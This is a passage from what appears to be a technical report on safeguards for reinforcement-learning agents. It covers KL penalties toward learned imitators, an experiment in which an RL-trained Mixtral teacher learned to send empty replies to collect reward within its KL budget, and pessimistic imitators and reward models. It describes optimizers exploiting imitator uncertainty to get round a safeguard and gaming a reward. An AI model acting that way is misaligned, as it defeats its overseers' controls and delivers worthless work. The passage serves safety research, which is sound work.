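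The agent also needs to know the set of possible mentor policies and to measure perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues chose these assumptions partly because Bayesian beliefs are hard to compute. But reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem, and an agent that misjudges similarity could act when it should ask the mentor for help.

### KL penalties towards a learned imitator

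Developers of language models already use a simpler rule, penalizing the KL divergence from a base policy. This would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were the trusted person's own, because the divergence is infinite whenever the agent gives any probability to an action that the person would never take. In practice, the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using an imitator instead can remove the protection.

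Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns pressing it a probability of 1%. The person's policy has a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the imitator's. A new policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator's policy but infinite divergence from the person's.

An optimizer can exploit the imitator's uncertainty much further. A careful Bayesian imitator must allow that people may behave differently in situations it has never seen, and it gives simpler behaviours higher probability. One possible rule is "imitate people until $E$ happens, then maximize reward". If the extra instructions in this rule take 30 bits, the imitator gives it a probability of about $2^{-30}$. After $E$, the optimizer can follow the rule for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 30 bits, or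 21 nats, the unit used for KL values in this report.

This limit doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or how long the agent runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, can be worse. Under that limit, an optimizer raises the probability only of actions that are best for the learned objective, even when the base is the trusted policy itself.

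### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether a real language model has this weakness, the researchers had Mixtral write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when another model rated the student's replies as positive. They used a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty, allowing the teacher 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

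The teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student then did the same. An empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty replies. After those, the imitator assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

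A policy that sampled from the original model but kept only one conversation in 22,000 would use up a budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, though they didn't measure this. In transcript comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the original model beat the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was just as common at 10 nats and more common at 20. A per-token limit can therefore be misleading, because the total it allows grows with the length of the conversation.

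Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is a much simpler strategy than seizing control of one's reward. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that an optimizer can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would rarely show. Quantilizers have a similar weakness, because their guarantee also depends on the base policy.

### Imitating with the lowest plausible probability

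The proposed repair is to make the imitator pessimistic. The imitator keeps only the leading models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose the earlier beliefs of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 now apply to four models of the person near the button, and the first three are the leading models. The probability of pressing is 0, 5% and 10% under those three, and 0 under the fourth. An ordinary Bayesian average gives pressing a probability of 2.3%. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, so any finite KL limit rules it out. Not pressing gets 90%, the lowest of the three estimates. The remaining 10% measures the disagreement among the models, and the imitator asks for help in that share of cases.

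If the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit towards the imitator is then at least as strict as one towards the demonstrator. The true model stays among the leading models with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold for inclusion is below $\delta$ times the true model's prior probability. With a prior probability of one in a million and a $\delta$ of 1%, the threshold must be below $10^{-8}$. A threshold that low may admit many models and lead to many questions.

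The cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, so the probabilities fall to zero. But they could fall as slowly as $t^{-0.4}$, which would mean about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible step, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities. Their reluctance is justified, because the members of the reward-model ensembles described earlier shared errors.

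A more practical approach trains pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to give cautious scores. Removing the KL penalty made the language model much worse when it was trained with the ordinary reward model, but better when it was trained with the pessimistic one, even though it moved far from its starting point. The experiments measured success by how often the model's responses won comparisons, and a model could win most of these and still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing something irreversible.
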